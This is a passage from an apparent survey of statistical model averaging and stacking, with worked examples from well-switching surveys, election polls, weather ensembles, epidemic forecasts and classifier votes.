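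*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) interprets the weights differently. It deals with Bayesian models written as computer programs, in which each path through the code acts as a separate model. It treats a stacking weight as the probability that a new data point is drawn from that model, not the probability that the model will give it the highest density. The two probabilities almost coincide for well-separated models, but they differ for the rain models, where the paper's interpretation is more accurate. Drawing from A's forecast 7/8 of the time and from B's 1/8 of the time would produce rain on 75% of days, and the ideal weight on A is 7/8, although A gives the outcome the higher probability on only 3/4 of days. If the truth isn't a weighted average of the models, however, no outcome is literally drawn from any of them.

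### Explaining a gain and predicting one

Yao calls $1-\rho$ a rough description of the models' diversity, and on its own it is very rough. It is 0.25 both for the rain models, where the gain is 0.007 nats, and for M1 and M2 at $q=0.75$, where the gain is 0.60 nats. The gains differ because $L$ is 0.69 for the rain models and 4.60 for M1 and M2.

Like KL divergence, $L$ comes from a ratio of the models' predictions. The divergence from M1 to M2 is the average log density ratio over outcomes drawn from M1. The margin is the absolute value of the same log ratio at outcomes drawn from the true process. How much the models differ therefore matters, but only where outcomes fall, so calling divergence between predictions "irrelevant" goes too far.

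The models that disagree only in the tails, whose divergence is 0.005 nats, illustrate the effect of this change. If every outcome lands in a tail, half on each side, then $L$ is ln 19 = 2.94 and $\rho$ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.78 nats, close to the actual gain of 0.83. If only 10% of outcomes land in the tails, the models tie on the other 90% and the bound is zero, though averaging still gains 0.083 nats. A single margin $L$ describes models that are far apart nearly everywhere, but it misses gains that come from a few outcomes with wide margins.

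A forecaster with two new models and no record of outcomes can compute the density ratio at any point, but can't find $\rho$ without knowing how often outcomes fall there. With a record, the forecaster can estimate both $\rho$ and the margins by comparing the models' densities on held-out observations. But stacking takes those same densities as its input, and its gain is then easy to measure directly on further held-out data. Yao and colleagues say they use the approximation only for theoretical assessment. It is much more useful for explaining why averaging helped than for predicting whether it will.

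Nor do the theorems cover the cost of estimating weights, which held stacking back in the small samples that Vassend tested.

### Later theory of the gain

Later work has mostly gone back to point forecasts, squared error and regression, where exact results are easier to get.

Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, examine six ways of averaging and give conditions under which each does at least as well as every member in the long run. For stacking, they assume that the models' forecasts are uncorrelated building blocks of the true process and that a weighted sum of enough of them can reproduce it. The stacked forecast's error then falls to the unavoidable noise, while a single model keeps an extra error equal to its squared distance from the truth. Stacking's advantage over a single model therefore depends on that model's distance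 from the truth, not on the models' distances from one another. This result relies heavily on the assumption that a weighted sum can reproduce the truth, and forecasters usually lack a set of models that can do so.

Peng and Yang (2022) note in *On improvability of model selection by model averaging* that averaging can beat selection by an arbitrarily large margin when all the candidate models have large biases that cancel out.

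Nested regressions, where each model contains all the variables of the one before, allow less of this. Peng and Yang found that averaging gives a substantial proportional improvement if the variables' importance declines slowly in the order they are added, and a negligible one if it declines fast. *From Model Selection to Model Averaging* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of nested models, in which variables can be added in groups.

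Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, explain the rate of decline. (This is a different Cui from the one who worked with Yang on non-nested regressions.) Suppose the variables enter in order of importance, and let $r$ be the strength of one variable's signal relative to the noise in estimating it. The ideal single model either includes the variable, which adds 1 unit of error from the noise, or leaves it out, which adds $r$ units from the missing signal. The ideal average includes it at a fraction of its estimated size, which adds $r/(1+r)$ units.

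| Signal relative to noise ($r$) | Error from the best single model | Error from the best average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

Averaging therefore helps most with variables whose signal is about as strong as the noise, and even there it removes only half the error. Cui and Yang prove that the gain is substantial exactly when such variables account for a substantial share of the best single model's error. The gain is also larger when many models of different sizes are nearly as good as the best one. As with a small $\rho$, no single model dominates, but here the models' predictions can be very close together.

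Their result has a practical advantage over the separation condition because they show how to estimate the gain from data. The estimate compares the lowest value of a standard criterion among single models with its lowest value among weighted averages. The criterion adds a penalty for complexity to a model's error on the data used to fit it. They can put a confidence interval around the estimate if the errors are normally distributed.

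For nested models, the gain comes from shrinking noisy estimates, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem. They write that shrinkage is surely not the whole explanation outside the nested case, and they hypothesize that stacking unlike models may also help because each captures something the others miss.

Cui and Yang's theory of non-nested regressions partly supports it. They show that as the data grow, the proportional gain of ideal averaging over ideal selection can vanish, approach a constant, or increase until averaging's error is negligible compared with that of the best single model. The outcome depends partly on how many candidates have a squared distance from the current average that exceeds their shortfall in accuracy relative to it. Distance between forecasts therefore enters the theory, as it does through $L$, but always together with a quantity that depends on the truth.

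When answers are simply right or wrong, the counterpart of a winning region is the set of questions that a weaker model gets right and the best model gets wrong. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) develops a formula based on such questions for weighted votes among language models, comparing a "rescue mass" with a "damage penalty". It cites a meta-analysis in which combinations did worse on average than their best member, and it reports finding no earlier formula for when adding a weaker model helps.

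## Well-switching in Bangladesh and polls in the 2016 US election

Nobody knows the true process, so forecasters have to estimate from past data where each model predicts best. Yao and colleagues (2021) do this with a survey about wells in Bangladesh and state polls from the 2016 US presidential election, and vary the models' weights accordingly.

### Scoring models one observation at a time

A model's leave-one-out score for an observation is the logarithm of the held-out density that stacking uses. Fitting a model 2,000 times to get 2,000 scores would be slow, so modellers usually fit it once and use Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which reweights the results of that fit to approximate what each of the 2,000 fits would have given.

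Model selection uses only the sum of a model's scores, which measures its overall accuracy. A modeller can find local differences by subtracting one model's scores from another's and plotting the differences against an input. If the points lie mostly above zero at one end of the plot and below it at the other, each model is better for some inputs.

Each point depends on a single outcome, so the plot is noisy. On a dry day, the rain model that forecast 40% scores 1.10 nats higher than the one that forecast 80%, even if the true chance of rain was 80%. A cluster of bad scores can mean that a model is wrong about a group of cases, or it can be due to chance. Yao and colleagues use the plot to explore data and get a smoother picture of local accuracy from weights that vary with the input.

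### Weights that vary with the input

Ordinary stacking gives each model a single weight for all the data. An alternative, which Yao and colleagues call no-pooling stacking, splits the data into cells, such as states or seasons, and runs stacking separately in each one. With enough data in every cell, these weights are the best possible.

Stacking weights overfit when a cell has little data. Suppose a cell in the rain example has only three days on record and the true chance of rain is 75%. The ideal weight on model A, which forecasts 80%, is 7/8. Stacking gives A a weight of 1 if it rained on all three days, 2/3 if it rained on two, and zero if it rained on one or none. That last case happens about 16% of the time, and the forecast for the cell then comes entirely from the worse model.

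Continuous inputs make this worse because each value usually has only one outcome. If the weights can vary freely, the best score at each input comes from putting all the weight on the model that gave the observed outcome the highest density. Yao and colleagues call this "purely over-fitting." Leave-one-out scores don't prevent it, because the weight at each input still depends on that one outcome.

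Hierarchical stacking is a compromise between one set of weights and a separate set for each cell. In cell $j$, model $k$ gets a number $\alpha_{jk}$, and the weights are

$$w_{jk}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{jk}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{\alpha_{jl}}},\qquad \alpha_{jK}=0,\qquad \alpha_{jk}\sim\mathrm{normal}(\mu_k,\sigma_k)$$

The first part makes the weights positive and sum to one. The last part pulls each cell's number towards a mean $\mu_k$ that all cells share, and $\sigma_k$ controls how far a cell's number can be from that mean. The result is ordinary stacking when every $\sigma_k$ is zero and no-pooling stacking when every $\sigma_k$ is infinite. Yao and colleagues estimate $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ from the data together with the weights, by treating the stacking score as the log likelihood of a Bayesian model and averaging the weights over its posterior distribution.

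A cell's final number is roughly a weighted average of its own unpooled estimate and the shared mean:

$$\alpha_{jk}\approx\frac{\alpha^{\text{unpooled}}_{jk}/\lambda^2+\mu_k/\sigma_k^2}{1/\lambda^2+1/\sigma_k^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the standard error of the unpooled estimate, which falls as the cell gets more data. Suppose there are two models, the shared mean is 0 (equal weights), $\sigma_k$ is 1, and one cell's own estimate is 3, which would give the first model a weight of 95%. If the standard error is 2, the formula gives a pooled estimate of 0.6 and a weight of 65%. With 16 times as much data, the standard error is 0.5, the pooled estimate is 2.4, and the weight is 92%.

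For a continuous input, Yao and colleagues let $\alpha$ change at one rate above the input's median and another below it. They reason that models predict better where they were fit to more data, so their accuracy can differ between the middle of the input's range and its tails. They also advise letting the weights depend on only a few inputs.

They illustrate the value of local weights with simulated data and two solutions of the same regression. One solution follows the training data more closely and has the better overall fit, so ordinary stacking gives it more weight, but it extrapolates badly. When the test inputs were spread more widely than the training inputs, hierarchical stacking beat ordinary stacking by up to about 0.2 nats per observation in parts of the range.

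### Five models of who wants to switch wells

The Bangladesh data come from a survey of 3,020 households in a small area with arsenic in its drinking water. Interviewers asked households whose wells had elevated arsenic levels whether they were interested in switching to a neighbour's well. The inputs are the arsenic level, the distance to the nearest known safe well, the household head's education, and whether anyone in the household belongs to a community organisation.

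Yao and colleagues fitted five logistic regressions, which add up the effects of the inputs on the log odds of wanting to switch:

1. Model 1 uses all four inputs, with arsenic as measured.
2. Model 2 uses the logarithm of the arsenic level instead.
3. Model 3 adds a flexible curve for arsenic.
4. Model 4 adds a flexible curve for distance.
5. Model 5 replaces four categories of education with years of schooling.

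Model 1 predicts poorly when arsenic is high. In this model, every extra unit of arsenic raises the log odds of wanting to switch by the same amount, so at the highest levels it forecasts that nearly everyone wants to switch. In model 2, each doubling of arsenic raises the log odds by a fixed amount, so the forecast rises more slowly. The plot of score differences shows 10 to 15 high-arsenic households that did not want to switch, which model 1 predicts much worse than model 2 does.

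A few such households can affect a model's score more than many correct forecasts. Suppose model 1 gives a household a 95% chance of wanting to switch and model 2 gives it 85%. If the household wants to switch, model 1 scores 0.11 higher. If it doesn't, model 1 scores 1.10 lower. Model 1 has the higher expected score only if more than 91% of households with these forecasts want to switch.

Hierarchical stacking gives model 1 a low weight, especially at high arsenic levels. The unpooled weights follow the same trend, but the gaps between the models' $\alpha$ values are orders of magnitude larger than under hierarchical stacking, so almost every weight is close to zero or one. The unpooled weights also change sharply for households with a high school education or more, which make up only 7% of the sample. Hierarchical stacking pulls this group's weights towards those of the other groups, so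 its weights show no clear dependence on education.

Yao sees this kind of information as a step towards better models, in this case by using the logarithm of arsenic. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for data from many locations, and in a simulation it uses separate stacking weights for each location to see where each model fits.

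Yao and colleagues fitted the models and weights to 2,000 households, tested the forecasts on the other 1,020, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Hierarchical stacking did best on all three measures.

- *Log score.* All the other methods scored lower, by no more than about 0.1 nats. A gap of 0.1 means that the better forecast gives the actual answers about 10% more probability, as a geometric mean. The unpooled weights scored higher than selection.
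- *Calibration.* The authors sorted the forecasts into 20 equal ranges of probability and compared each range with the share of households in it that wanted to switch. The average gap was lowest for hierarchical stacking and highest for the unpooled weights, which suggests that the unpooled forecasts were overconfident. All the gaps were large, at roughly 0.15 to 0.25, but every range counts equally, even if it contains very few households.
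- *Worst cases.* The authors took each method's 10 to 200 worst-scoring test households. Hierarchical stacking had the best average score however many they included.

These improvements are small, and the forecasts aren't very good. Average scores ranged from about −0.6 to −0.8, while a forecast of 50% for every household would score −0.69. The five regressions use the same four inputs, so they are much too alike for the theorems about local separation to guarantee any gain.

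Yao and colleagues repeated the test with training samples of 100 to 1,200 households. The unpooled weights did especially badly with small samples, probably worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Selection stopped improving beyond a moderate sample size. Hierarchical stacking again did best on every measure. But Vassend found that stacking can still struggle with small samples, even with a penalty that shrinks the weights towards a default.

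### Eight models of the 2016 polls

The second data set contains state and national polls from about 40 weeks of the 2016 campaign. The task was to forecast how many of the respondents in each poll who supported a major-party candidate would support the Democrat. The scores therefore measure how well the models forecast the next week's polls, not the election result.

Seven of the eight candidate models are closely related. One is a Bayesian model that combines polls with "fundamentals," meaning background conditions such as the economy. The other six each change one part of it, by dropping the fundamentals, giving the trend a longer memory, dropping some or all of the corrections for differences between polls, adding the S&P 500 stock index, or no longer sharing information between states. The eighth candidate relies on fundamentals.

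For each week, Yao and colleagues fitted the models to all earlier polls and forecast that week's polls. They estimated the weights from forecasts made in the previous four weeks, because the models' relative accuracy could change during the campaign. The four-week window was arbitrary, but a 60-day window gave a similar pattern. The hierarchical and unpooled weights could differ by state.

Hierarchical stacking did best overall, followed by ordinary stacking, no-pooling stacking and selection. The paper later describes no-pooling stacking as the worst in every group of states, which is inconsistent with ranking selection last. It may mean the worst of the averaging methods, which would exclude selection.

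The overall gaps were up to about 0.2 nats per poll, judging by the scale of Yao and colleagues' charts. That is about 22% more probability for the actual result, a larger effect than in the wells example. In some weeks the gap reached roughly 1.5 nats.

In states with fewer than 15 polls, ordinary stacking did about as well as hierarchical stacking, because there was too little data to learn a state's own weights. Hierarchical stacking did better in states with more polls. Unpooled weights were unstable in states with few polls, such as Rhode Island and West Virginia, but did well in Florida and North Carolina near election day, when there were many polls.

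A second version of hierarchical stacking let similar states share more information. Similarity was based on past election results, racial makeup, education and other data. This gave a slight improvement early in the year and in states with few polls.

### Why the advantage shrank

Hierarchical stacking's lead was largest at the start of the year and shrank as election day approached. Yao and colleagues explain that as the number of polls grew, the models became more accurate and more alike. Some of the models differ only in their priors, the assumptions a Bayesian model starts from, which matter less as data accumulate. When the models make nearly the same forecast, changing their weights makes little difference.

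This supports the forecasters' old rule that averaging helps most when models differ, but it is weak evidence. More polls made the models more alike, made each one more accurate, and gave the stacking methods more data for estimating weights. The extra data would narrow the gap between unpooled and hierarchical weights even if the models stayed as different as before. The paper doesn't report a measure of how similar the models were each week, so readers can't check how closely the gain followed similarity.

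The polls mainly support one half of the rule, that averaging helps little when models are similar. That half is almost bound to be true, since averaging identical models changes nothing. Testing the other half, that averaging can help a lot when models are very different, would require comparing more and less diverse lists of models.

### Later tests by other researchers

There have been few independent tests on real data since 2024, and the gains have been modest.

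*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (Lamirel, Moya and colleagues, 2026) predicts the masses and radii of stars from measurements such as temperature and brightness. It uses 488 stars and keeps 20% for testing. Its three models are a Gaussian process, which assumes that stars with similar measurements have similar masses and radii; a neural network; and a sum of many small decision trees. The table shows average log scores on the test stars. These scores can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1.

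| Quantity | Gaussian process | Neural network | Decision trees | Hierarchical stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Radius | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.87 | 1.51 |

For mass, the gain over the best single model was 0.034 nats, with a standard error of 0.024, so it could easily be chance. For radius there was no gain. The paper's explanation is that radius has a simpler relationship with the inputs, which leaves "less model diversity for the stacking procedure to exploit."

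Diversity here has to mean that different models are better for different stars. The radius forecasts differ more from each other than the mass forecasts do, but averaging helped them less because the model that differed, the decision trees, was worse than the others. The decision trees' intervals for radius were much too wide, containing 99% of the test stars when they should have contained about 68%, while the neural network's contained 69%. For mass, the three models' intervals contained between 84% and 88%. The neural network's mass forecasts got more weight for unusual stars with little training data, and the Gaussian process's got more weight where the relationship was smooth.

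Lamirel and colleagues don't compare hierarchical stacking with ordinary stacking of the same three models, so their results don't show how much the varying weights contributed. *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking* (Wakayama and Sugasawa, 2024) makes that comparison for point forecasts. Its method also lets weights vary with the input and shrinks the variation, but it minimises squared error and allows negative weights. Wakayama and Sugasawa predicted 8,768 land prices around Tokyo from about 186,000 earlier ones, using separate models for areas of three sizes and weights that varied by place and time.

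| Forecast | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|
| Prefecture-level model | 34.9 |
| Ward-level model | 23.8 |
| Station-level model | 19.6 |
| Equal weights | 18.3 |
| Ordinary stacking | 17.2 |
| Weights that vary by place and time | 16.5 |

Ordinary stacking reduced the error by 2.4 percentage points compared with the best single model, and varying the weights reduced it by another 0.7, so more than three quarters of the gain came from ordinary stacking. In the paper's simulations, varying the weights clearly helped when the best model changed from place to place, but hardly helped when one model was best almost everywhere.

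Adding models can also make hierarchical stacking worse. In *Fusion of Gaussian Processes Predictions with Monte Carlo Sampling*, Ajirak, Waxman and colleagues (2024) tested it on 1,000 simulated observations from a mixture of three functions. They divided half of the training data among the models and used the other half to estimate the weights. As the number of models grew from two to five, the stacked forecasts got worse, probably in large part because each model had less data to learn from. Methods that fitted the models and the weights together improved over the same range.

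*Bridging Models and Modalities* (2026) compares a stacked forecast with a model based on street tests. The stacked forecast did much better on lab tests, where the street-based model sometimes failed badly, but worse on street tests.

Insurers also use hierarchical stacking. Haines and Goold (2024) released *BayesBlend*, then the only software package for it. The package can blend the predictions of any set of Bayesian models, and its real-world examples come from insurance losses, the authors' own field. *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk* (2024), which uses the same package, says its authors often use hierarchical stacking in practice because they expect different models to do better in different contexts. However, its worked example gives each model a single weight and doesn't report how much varying the weights would help.

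## Weather forecasts: averaging models that are too confident

In the wells and polls data, averaging helped because different models did better on different observations. In weather forecasting, much of the gain seems to come simply from widening the predictive distribution, since each model's own distribution tends to be too narrow.

A weather centre usually runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 30 of 50 runs are warmer than normal, the centre forecasts a 60% chance of warmer-than-normal weather. Meteorologists call these runs an ensemble, and the pooled runs of several models a multi-model. Forecasts are calibrated if outcomes fall inside their intervals as often as stated, and overconfident if the intervals are too narrow, for example if 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes.

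Forecasts that combine several models often do better than the best of those models alone. In *Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) asked how adding worse models to the best one can improve forecasts.

### A generator of synthetic forecasts

Real models differ in many ways at once, so Weigel and colleagues built a generator of artificial forecasts. It could produce calibrated ensembles of any size and skill, and a separate setting made them overconfident. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, sets out a later version:

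$$x=\mu+\varepsilon_x,\qquad f_i=\mu+\varepsilon_\beta+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $x$ is the outcome, such as a summer's average temperature relative to normal. The signal $\mu$ is the predictable part of $x$, such as the effect of an unusually warm ocean, and $\varepsilon_x$ is noise that no model can predict. Run $i$ of a model gives the forecast $f_i$. The error $\varepsilon_\beta$ is common to all of a model's runs, while $\varepsilon_i$ differs from run to run.

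The size of the signal relative to the noise determines how much skill is possible. Calibration depends on $\varepsilon_\beta$ and $\varepsilon_i$. If $\varepsilon_\beta$ is zero and $\varepsilon_i$ varies as much as $\varepsilon_x$, the runs are statistically indistinguishable from the outcome and the forecast is calibrated. If $\varepsilon_\beta$ is not zero and $\varepsilon_i$ varies less, the forecast is sharp but centred on the wrong value.

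The same three researchers measured success with a skill score they had named in a conference abstract, *Can multi-model combination really enhance the predictive skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* (2006). It is based on the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories such as cold, normal and warm by adding up the squared differences between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and what happened. The skill score rescales this so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the long-run frequencies. A multi-model has more runs than any of its members, which makes its probabilities less noisy even if the models are identical. The researchers used a "debiased" version of the score, which corrects for that advantage.

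In one study, pooling forecasts from several models could beat the best single model, but only if the single models were overconfident. Pooling reduced the average error of the forecast's centre and widened its spread, which helped because probabilistic scores penalise overconfidence. Even adding a poor model could help. The same was true of the real seasonal temperature forecasts from the DEMETER project.

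Weigel later added that a poor model helps only if it is poor because of overconfidence. A seasonal model that can't simulate El Niño lacks part of the signal, so adding it to models that can simulate it would lower their combined skill.

### How averaging changes the width

If the members of a linear pool have means $m_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the pool's mean $\bar m$ is the weighted average of theirs, and its variance is

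$$\sigma^2=\sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i\,(m_i-\bar m)^2$$

The pool's stated variance is the members' average variance plus the spread of their means, $S$. By the ambiguity decomposition, the pool's squared error is the members' average squared error minus $S$. So if the members' variances are too small by $2S$, the pool's variance is exactly right. If the members' variances are right, the pool's is too large by $2S$.

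Suppose two models forecast temperature in the generator's setup. The noise has a variance of 2, and each model's own error $\varepsilon_\beta$ also has a variance of 2, independent of the other's. Each model then misses by about 2 degrees (the square root of 4), and their forecasts typically differ by 2 degrees, for example 9 and 11. The spread $S$ is 1. The table assumes normal forecasts and equal weights. It compares overconfident models, which allow only for the noise, with models that also allow for their own error.

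| | Both forecasts too narrow | Both forecasts the right width |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation each model states | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Typical error of each model | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation the pool states | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Typical error of the pool's centre | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expected log score of each model | −2.27 | −2.11 |
| Expected log score of the pool | −2.01 | −2.03 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.25 | 0.08 |

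The centres disagree by the same amount in both columns. Averaging fully corrects the variance of the narrow forecasts but makes the calibrated ones about 29% too wide. The calibrated pair still gains because its centre improves, but its gain is less than a third of the narrow pair's.

Because the two models are equally accurate, this gain over the members' mean score is also the gain over the best member. If one model scored 0.3 nats better than the other, the mean score would be 0.15 nats below the better model's. As a rough guide, a gain of 0.25 would then be enough for the averaged forecast to beat the better model, and a gain of 0.08 would not. So the same disagreement can make the averaged forecast better or worse than its best member, depending on whether the members were calibrated. Checking whether the members' variances are too small requires past outcomes.

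### Calibrated forecasts with different information

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that widening is a general property of linear pools. Their proof uses the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast is calibrated, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or 0.083. Forecasts that are too narrow often leave the outcome far out in a tail, which raises the variance, and forecasts that are too wide lower it. The pool's probability is the weighted average of its members' probabilities, so it can't vary more than the most variable of them. If the members are all calibrated but their forecasts differ, its variance is below 1/12, so the pool is too wide.

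Two corrections have been suggested. The spread-adjusted pool narrows or widens each model's forecast distribution around its median by a common factor before averaging. The beta-transformed pool passes the averaged cumulative probabilities through a flexible curve, which can move probability from the tails to the middle. Both need past outcomes to set the adjustment.

Gneiting and Ranjan simulated an outcome that is the sum of four variables plus noise. Three forecasters all know the same variable, and each also knows one that the others don't. Each forecast is calibrated given what its forecaster knows. Gneiting and Ranjan estimated the weights and adjustments from 500 outcomes and tested them on 500 more.

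| Forecast | Variance of the probability at the outcome (ideal 0.083) | Typical stated standard deviation | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | −1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The linear pool is clearly too wide, yet it beats the best member by 0.07 nats. Recalibrating the pool raises the gain to about 0.11 nats. Each forecast contains information the others lack, so the pool combines more information than any one member has, and the recalibrated pool can be sharper than every member.

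This seems to contradict the 2008 finding that averaging helps only overconfident models. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about information. In the later version of the generator, all models capture the same signal, so two calibrated models issue the same forecast and averaging them gains nothing. In a comment on the 2008 article, Weigel and Bowler (2009) introduced two improved generators. Combining calibrated forecasts can raise skill in one but not in the other. They argue that the first may suit forecasts a few days or weeks ahead and the second seasonal ones, so the 2008 finding may hold for seasonal forecasts but not for shorter-range ones.

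### Averaging or recalibrating

Weigel and colleagues found that inflating the spread of the best model's forecasts didn't improve them as much as averaging models did. The variance argument explains why, since inflation corrects the stated spread but leaves the centre of the forecast where it was.

A better recalibration also pulls the centre of the forecast towards the long-run average. According to Weigel, this removes some of the signal along with the error, whereas averaging models with independent errors cancels the errors and keeps the signal. In practice there are few models and their errors are often highly correlated, so a recalibrated single model often does as well as an average of several models, or better.

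Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, compared pooling several models with correcting a single one, using forecasts up to 15 days ahead from nine weather centres. Pooling all nine models did not beat the best one, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but pooling the best four did. Pools that left out the ECMWF model could not beat it. Once the researchers had corrected the ECMWF model's systematic errors and spread, using forecasts rerun for the past 18 years, it did as well as the multi-model pool or better. This is fairly strong evidence that calibration accounts for much of the gain from pooling, though only when one model is clearly superior and has a long record to correct it with.

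Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the benefit of averaging to diversity. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, they combined three models' temperature forecasts for sites in the United Kingdom in the winter of 2024–25. Two of the models, the Met Office's regional model and one from ECMWF, simulate the physics of the atmosphere, and the third is ECMWF's AI model. In each two-model blend, the better model got 80% of the weight. The blend of the Met Office and AI models beat both of them at every lead time from one to five days, and so did a blend of all three models.

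Blending the two ECMWF models gave worse forecasts than blending either one with the Met Office model at almost all lead times. The paper attributes this to similar errors, since the AI model learned from data that the ECMWF physics model had helped to create. Its calculations suggest that this similarity played a more modest role. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome over all thresholds. Lower is better, and disagreement between models reduces the blend's score just as it reduces squared error. Two days ahead, that reduction equalled about 12% of the blend's score for the Met Office and AI models, 11% for the Met Office and ECMWF physics models, and 9% for the two ECMWF models. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues acknowledge that the members' mean scores matter most for overall skill. The Met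 Office model was the most accurate except on day five, and it had most of the weight in the better blends. The researchers ranked the models by their accuracy in the test period itself, which gives the blends some benefit of hindsight.

The study tested calibration separately, with equal weights on the AI model and the Met Office's global model. Correcting each model before blending improved the blend, and correcting the blend itself improved it further, especially at short lead times. The second improvement is what Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem would suggest. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that diversity, the usual reason for combining forecasts, also inflates the spread of the combined forecast.

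### Influenza and COVID-19

Epidemic forecasters face a similar choice, and some of their experiments change the kind of average while keeping the models fixed. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of weekly influenza hospitalisations in the United States from 42 models over two seasons, 2021 to 2023. They used both the linear pool and an average of the models' quantiles, which takes, for example, the mean of the models' 95th percentiles. In theory, averaging quantiles gives the same mean as the linear pool and never a larger variance. The weighted interval score in the table extends absolute error to whole distributions, and lower scores are better.

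| Forecast | Weighted interval score | Outcomes inside 50% intervals | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 31.9 | 40% | 85% |
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 39.5 | 46% | 78% |

The linear pool scored 13% better than the mean of quantiles, but its point forecasts were only 4% more accurate, so most of the difference must come from the width of the distributions. The wider distributions helped in the 2022–23 season, which had an unusually large and early peak, but the narrower averages were more dependable in the milder season before it. Models tended to be more overconfident in longer-range COVID-19 projections. For these, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) found that a linear pool without the highest and lowest values consistently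 outperformed its component models.

The influenza pool did not beat its best member, even though that model was overconfident. The 95% intervals of the three best single models contained only 70% to 85% of outcomes, but the best of them still scored 7% better than the pool, probably because the pool gave equal weight to many much weaker models.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, blame a lack of diversity instead. In the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the combined forecast had 66% of the error of a naïve forecast that repeats the last value, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model. Dudley and Eisenberg calculated that errors from different models had an average correlation of about 0.60, and argue that modellers should aim for independent errors as well as accuracy.

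Their illustration of the benefit of independence is too optimistic. They reason that averaging 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each at 95% of the naïve error, would reduce the error to about 3%. But averaging divides the *variance* of the error by 28, so the typical error falls only by the square root of 28, to about 18%. That is still far better than the hub's 66%, so their argument still holds. By Käso's formula, averaging models with a correlation of 0.60 would reduce the error from 87% for a typical model to about 68%, close to the hub's result. The match is only suggestive, since the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the accuracy figures from forecasts of deaths.

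A more direct test found no clear benefit from diversity. *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined COVID-19 forecasts* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) used a year of forecasts for five European countries to test every combination of the available models that the data allowed. Combinations of different types of model, such as mechanistic and statistical ones, did not clearly outperform combinations of a single type. A numerical measure of the distance between the models' predictions also had no clear relationship with accuracy. Adding more models did help, mostly up to about four. Choosing the models that had recently performed best gave no consistent advantage.

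Becker and colleagues note that this conflicts with the ambiguity decomposition. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because their comparison doesn't hold the members' average accuracy fixed. They also combined the forecasts by taking the median of the quantiles, which doesn't widen the result as a linear pool does. A third reason is that their score behaves like absolute error. If two models forecast 4 and 12 and the outcome is 7, their absolute errors average 4 and the averaged forecast misses by 1. If the outcome is 20, the errors average 12 and the averaged forecast also misses by 12, so the disagreement doesn't help. When an epidemic turns and most models miss on the same side, disagreement between them helps little under this score.

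There were also no near-duplicates or clearly poor models, and few combinations of a single type, so a moderate effect of diversity could have gone unnoticed.

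## Classifiers and neural networks: testing measures of diversity

In the European COVID-19 forecasts, a numerical measure of distance between the models was not clearly related to accuracy. Machine-learning researchers have tested such measures most directly on classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, such as benign and malignant tumours. Researchers often combine classifiers' answers by majority vote, and the usual score is the error rate, the share of cases a classifier gets wrong.

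### Two measures and a table of votes

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity. Two of them are easy to compute by hand:

- *Disagreement* is the share of cases on which exactly one of two classifiers is right.
- *Double fault* is the share of cases on which both are wrong.

With more than two classifiers, each measure is an average over all pairs. If there are only two categories, a forecaster can compute disagreement before the outcome is known, because when two classifiers give different answers, exactly one is right. Computing double fault always requires knowing the outcome.

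Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example of three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 cases, while their majority vote is right on only 17. They compare this trio with another in which each classifier is also right on 18 cases. The correct answers overlap differently in the second trio, and its majority vote does better than any single classifier.

| Classifiers that are right | Majority vote | Cases in losing trio | Cases in winning trio |
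|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Right | 7 | 3 |
| Two | Right | 10 | 22 |
| One | Wrong | 13 | 1 |
| None | Wrong | 0 | 4 |

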